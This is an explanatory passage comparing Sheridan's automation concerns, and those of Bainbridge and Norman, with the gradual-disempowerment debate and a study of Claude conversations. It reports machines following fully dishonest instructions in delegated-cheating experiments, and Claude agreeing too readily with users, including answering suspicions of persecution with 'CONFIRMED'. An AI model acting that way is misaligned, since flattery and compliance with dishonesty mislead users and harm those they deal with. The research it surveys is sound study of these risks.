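The best-known recent experiments on responsibility concern cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks to a machine when they could profit from dishonesty. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to Euro Security's *Deception and fraud* (2025). In one task, participants could profit if the machine reported a die roll as higher than it was. Some trained the machine by choosing honest or biased example data, while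 others set it a general goal somewhere between honesty and profit.

People cheated more when they could get a dishonest result without saying explicitly what they wanted. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, adds that this held whether people chose to delegate or had to. Even when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some avoided asking directly for dishonesty. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

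The experiments measured requests to cheat, not how responsible people felt, so the results fit the idea of avoiding responsibility but do not establish it. A participant might feel fully responsible but prefer not to say the dishonest thing aloud. It is also unclear whether the computer was the cause, because people giving written instructions did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. The larger difference was that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The participants were also giving orders for a short task, whereas Sheridan's supervisor watches a process for years and may be blamed for something nobody ordered.

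### Tasks, feedback or the computer itself

Sheridan attributed the effects to the computer's position between the person and the work. Two other writers agreed that many of these effects occur but attributed them to a more specific cause.

Bainbridge argues that problems arise from the tasks automation leaves to people. Operators who no longer control a process lose the fine timing that control requires, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process swing back and forth around its target. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Monitoring is also difficult, because people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the computer was given the job because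 it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to check them.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. She presented no new data, but she cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979) in which operators of more controllable processes had less stress and a greater feeling of achievement, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automation. This finding fits poorly with a simple version of Sheridan's argument, although it is only a correlation.

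Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed problems with automation on poor feedback. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot corrected for fuel leaking from one wing, and the crew found out only because the second officer noticed an odd gauge reading. Norman compared the autopilot to a human first officer at the controls. The flying would be just as automatic from the captain's point of view, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

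Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, and the first officer did not realise because the captain rarely answered callouts anyway. The crash shows that silence can be dangerous without a computer, but it does not rule out that computers add to the danger. Norman also conceded that the information had been available in all three cases, since the autopilots physically turned the control wheel. Norman took part in an informal simulator re-creation of the fuel leak, in which the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report. Crews needed something closer to cockpit conversation, but Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

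An experiment could distinguish between the three accounts. Suppose operators run the same automated plant for a year, some with a system that explains what it is correcting for, some with regular manual practice, some with both and some with neither. If explanation alone let them catch faults and take over well, Norman would be right. If they understood the fault but handled it clumsily unless they had practised, the result would favour Bainbridge. Sheridan's wider claim would gain support if operators with both still felt that the work was not theirs or that they were not responsible for its results.

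Existing findings only suggest an answer. The Asiana 214 crash fits Norman's account well, because automatic control of airspeed stopped after a change that nobody noticed. But it also fits Bainbridge's account, in which a person takes over part of an automated task at a bad moment. The Polish result, if it is real, fits neither account. The AI marked its findings on the screen, and the doctors still did almost half their examinations without it, so they had both feedback and practice. Argote's operators could see their robot clearly and still felt beaten by it.

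### How well each effect stands up

| Effect | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Mystification | Asiana 214; Norman's autopilot cases; Zuboff's interviews | Well supported, but its frequency is unknown |
| Misplaced trust | Reliance on automation in the Asiana crash; the analyst who recalculated everything | Well supported as both too much and too little trust |
| Separation from the task | Zuboff's interviews; Norman's cases | Well supported; how much harm it does may depend on feedback |
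| Isolation | Zuboff's interviews; Argote's three operators | Some support, from small or uncounted samples |
| Erratic workload | Workload named as a factor in the Asiana crash | Some support |
| Deskilling | Vallas and the Polish study for it; Hull, Argote, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies against it | Disputed |
| Centralised control | Zuboff's bill collectors; Vallas on lost autonomy | Disputed as an effect of technology rather than of management |
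| Dependence, inferiority and enslavement | Operators comparing themselves with the robot | Barely tested |
| Abandonment of responsibility | Köbis on delegated cheating; Zuboff's faked entries | Barely tested |
| Sense of not being productive | Ekkers on feelings of achievement | Barely tested |
| Unemployment | Half of Argote's respondents expected robots to displace workers | Not measured in these studies, beyond workers' expectations |

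The best-supported effects are those that can be observed in a cockpit or control room. There is much less evidence about responsibility, which Sheridan cared about most. Researchers could test it directly by varying whether operators had approved an automated action that proved to be an error, failed to veto it, or never heard of it. They could then ask the operators who should answer for the error, and check whether those who felt less responsible also supervised less carefully.

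## Comparison with later worries about human disempowerment by AI

In his 2014 essay, Sheridan connected his worry about automation with a warning in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Its author, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that comes to life and obeys its maker. As Sheridan summarised the book, a computer resembles the golem because it carries out its program, which may not be what its users want or expect. Sheridan's example was Asiana Flight 214, whose autopilot began to climb when the pilot wanted to descend.

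Wiener warned about the gap between an instruction and what the person giving it meant. The more recent hypothesis of gradual disempowerment holds that people could lose control even if AI systems followed instructions fairly well. They would lose influence over society step by step as AI replaced their part in the economy, culture and the state. The hypothesis shares several concerns with Sheridan's work, but there is no evidence that he influenced it.

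### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) begin with the reasons institutions serve people, one of which is that institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People who can withhold their work or consent therefore have some bargaining power, even in a country without fair elections.

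AI weakens this need when it does the work better or more cheaply. An employer that switches to AI gains an advantage, so its competitors have to follow or lose business. Workers lose their wages and their power to strike. A state that can live on revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. Kulveit continued the argument in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*. One commenter there compared such a state to rulers with gold mines near a port, who don't have to pay for schools and roads as rulers who depend on skilled labour do.

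The argument about culture is similar. Ideas that made people unproductive, or killed them, used to weaken the societies that adopted them. If AI did the work and produced most of what people read and watched, such ideas could spread without that check. The losses would also reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become impossible to reverse, so they call it an existential catastrophe. The process doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that sets out to seize power.

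People may not have to be needed in order to be looked after. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that modern economies already support many people who contribute nothing. Someone replied that those who do contribute care about their relatives. That may explain why pensioners are safe today, but it is less reassuring about a future in which nobody's work is needed.

### Criticism and replies

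In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson doubted that the process would disempower everyone. He argued that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. Governments could tax any income that AI systems kept for themselves. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems for warnings, and would have strong reasons to cooperate. Davidson concluded that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI, which has goals its users do not share, or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. He guessed that either outcome was about ten times more likely than well-aligned AI disempowering everyone.

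Supporters of the argument reply that ownership and taxation protect people only while a state enforces them, and the argument also questions whether the state would stay loyal to people. Kulveit calls this habit of assuming that some other part of society will solve the problem a "shell game". Supporters add that formal power does not guarantee real control. British tax officials, for example, collect revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government uses it. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution rather than through gradual, unnoticed change.

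In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors also replied that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, they might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. AI diplomats for several local governments might end an arms race, or they might race to commit themselves to positions they could not abandon. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

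Davidson's criticism is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. But it would be little comfort to Sheridan's operators, because it hardly matters to them whether they lose their influence to a few owners or to nobody in particular.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas historically people have organised against new technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect, just as depositors who fear a bank failure can cause one.

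Zuboff's study supports Jedlička on a small scale, since some bill collectors faked entries and bank analysts ignored a new system. But both groups could resist because their employers still needed them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think it would become less effective over time.

### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

Because no experiment can test gradual disempowerment on a whole society, researchers have looked for a smaller version of it in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of the co-authors had worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

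They defined people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings on a test set fell within one level of a human's rating, although this is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels.

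| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Under 1% |

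Severe cases are rare, but at a hundred million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 of them daily. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of favourable ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

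Favourable ratings could encourage developers to train chatbots that disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this concern by using a standard model of human preferences to pick the highest-scoring answers to 360 artificial prompts. This did not raise or lower the share of disempowering answers much.

Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. The study covers only one product, and because it treats each conversation separately, it cannot show whether anyone became less capable over months of use. It also does not test whether institutions stop serving people they no longer need.

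### Four shared concerns

Misplaced trust takes a somewhat different form in the chatbot study than in Sheridan's article, where users misjudge a machine because they cannot see how it works. In the study, users were most often at risk of false beliefs because Claude agreed with them too readily, sometimes answering suspicions of persecution with "CONFIRMED". Most of the users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, whereas an autopilot error eventually shows up in the aircraft's speed or height.

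Sheridan and Sharma and colleagues both discuss lost skills. Sheridan includes them in his list without distinguishing losses that disempower people from those that do not. For Sharma and colleagues, a loss matters when people needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge what they value or act on it. By this standard, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, because they can still go where they want.

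*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) extends the concern from individuals to organisations. A firm that replaces staff with AI may maintain its output while losing the apprenticeships and peer review that produce experts, a condition the paper calls "capability debt". The conflicting colonoscopy studies could not have detected this because they followed doctors who had already trained.

Sheridan's worry that people would abandon responsibility is harder to match with later worries. Some of Claude's users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". In the second remark, the user blames the machine, as Sheridan feared. The first may show the opposite, since the user has noticed that the message did not express their own wishes. Gradual disempowerment, however, does not require anyone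 to behave irresponsibly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how each choice to delegate could be reasonable while the choices together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions.

Sheridan's view of centralised control is closer to Davidson's than to Kulveit's. In Sheridan's 1991 list, managers gain the control that workers lose, and Davidson likewise expects power to pass to other people. Kulveit and colleagues think even the people formally in charge could end up approving whatever their institutions' AI systems recommend.

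### Operators and incentives

Sheridan begins with an operator and a machine, and his main remedies are education, participation and better design. Gradual disempowerment can occur even if all of these remedies work, because it arises from competition between firms and between states.

Suppose the chemical plant's operator has a display that explains everything, practises cold starts every month and sits on the committee that chooses new equipment, so she is neither mystified nor unhappy. Her employer still has a reason to close the control room if a rival plant runs safely without operators at a lower cost. A system that waits for a person to approve each action is slower than one higher on Sheridan's scale of automation that allows a few seconds for a veto. Competition can therefore push a firm up the scale even if nobody there wants to lose control.

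Worker participation is an especially vulnerable remedy, since employers listen to workers partly because they need them. If AI removes that need, workers lose influence over the decisions Sheridan wanted them to help make. Participation would then need support from outside the workplace, such as a law requiring employers to consult workers.

People's feelings are also a poor guide to whether they are losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over the direction of civilisation. The feelings on Sheridan's list could all improve while people's influence declined, as with job satisfaction in the dispute over Marx.

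### Whether automation "never will" replace people

In his 1991 address, Sheridan wrote that automation "has not replaced people and never will". He thought some combination of people and machines was better than either alone, usually with the person as supervisor. He also noted that several promised technologies had not arrived, including versatile industrial robots and AI for medical diagnosis and language translation.

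Machine translation is now routine, and AI marks suspicious growths for doctors during colonoscopies. The Claude study itself shows how far AI has replaced human work. One person would need about sixty working years to read its 1.5 million conversations at five minutes each. AI models read and rated the conversations, wrote the summaries and sorted them into categories, while people designed the study, checked samples and interpreted the results. Those people were supervisors in Sheridan's sense, so he was right about the role that remained, but the models did work that would once have needed a large staff.

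Sheridan's claim that a combination of people and machines is always better was a judgement about the machines of his time. It stops being true of a task once a person no longer improves the result enough to justify the cost or delay. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ people, machines or both, describes two ways this could happen. In one, firms continuously reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. In the other, an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, and a small improvement in AI makes the machine-only firms cheaper and drives all the human-only firms out of business, so workers could lose their jobs even if their employer had never automated anything.

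The model does not predict when either will happen or in which industries, but it is no longer reasonable to forecast that they will never happen. In late 2026, people supervise a great deal of automated work, but AI can also take over supervisory tasks such as planning and monitoring, so people cannot count on keeping that role.

### Who decides what is good

In his late-1980s paper, Sheridan suggested that the last human role might be to decide what is good, and added, "No one that I know asserts that a computer can do that!" If he meant that a computer cannot produce a value judgement, he turned out to be wrong. Users asked Claude whether they had behaved badly and whether a partner was manipulative, and it sometimes gave a verdict and told them to leave. Some users appear to have ended relationships because of those answers. Claude could take over the decision without understanding goodness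 because these users accepted what it told them.

Sheridan may instead have meant that such decisions belong to people, and no improvement in AI can refute that. Davidson disputes it on other grounds, arguing that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. His argument is persuasive where everyone agrees on the goal and AI is better at reaching it, as with finding a safer dose of a medicine. It is weaker where people disagree about the goal. An AI might predict more accurately than a town's residents how a new chemical plant would affect their health and incomes, but the prediction would not settle how much risk they should accept for the jobs.

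The residents could ask the AI to apply their own values. But a computer that advises on decisions needs some measure of which outcomes are better, and Sheridan thought it difficult or impossible to get an exact one from the people it serves. With an approximate measure, the machine may, like the golem, pursue what people managed to specify rather than what they care about.

Deferring to AI is not always a loss of power, and Sharma and colleagues point out that people also defer sensibly to parents and experts. A practical test is whether people could take the decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A formal right to overrule the machine would not be enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which institutions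 delegate decisions to save time, people lose the ability to make them, and nobody can then challenge the results. Bainbridge wanted plant operators to keep practising manual control for much the same reason. People who want to be able to overrule AI on questions of value would likewise have to keep making some of those judgements themselves.
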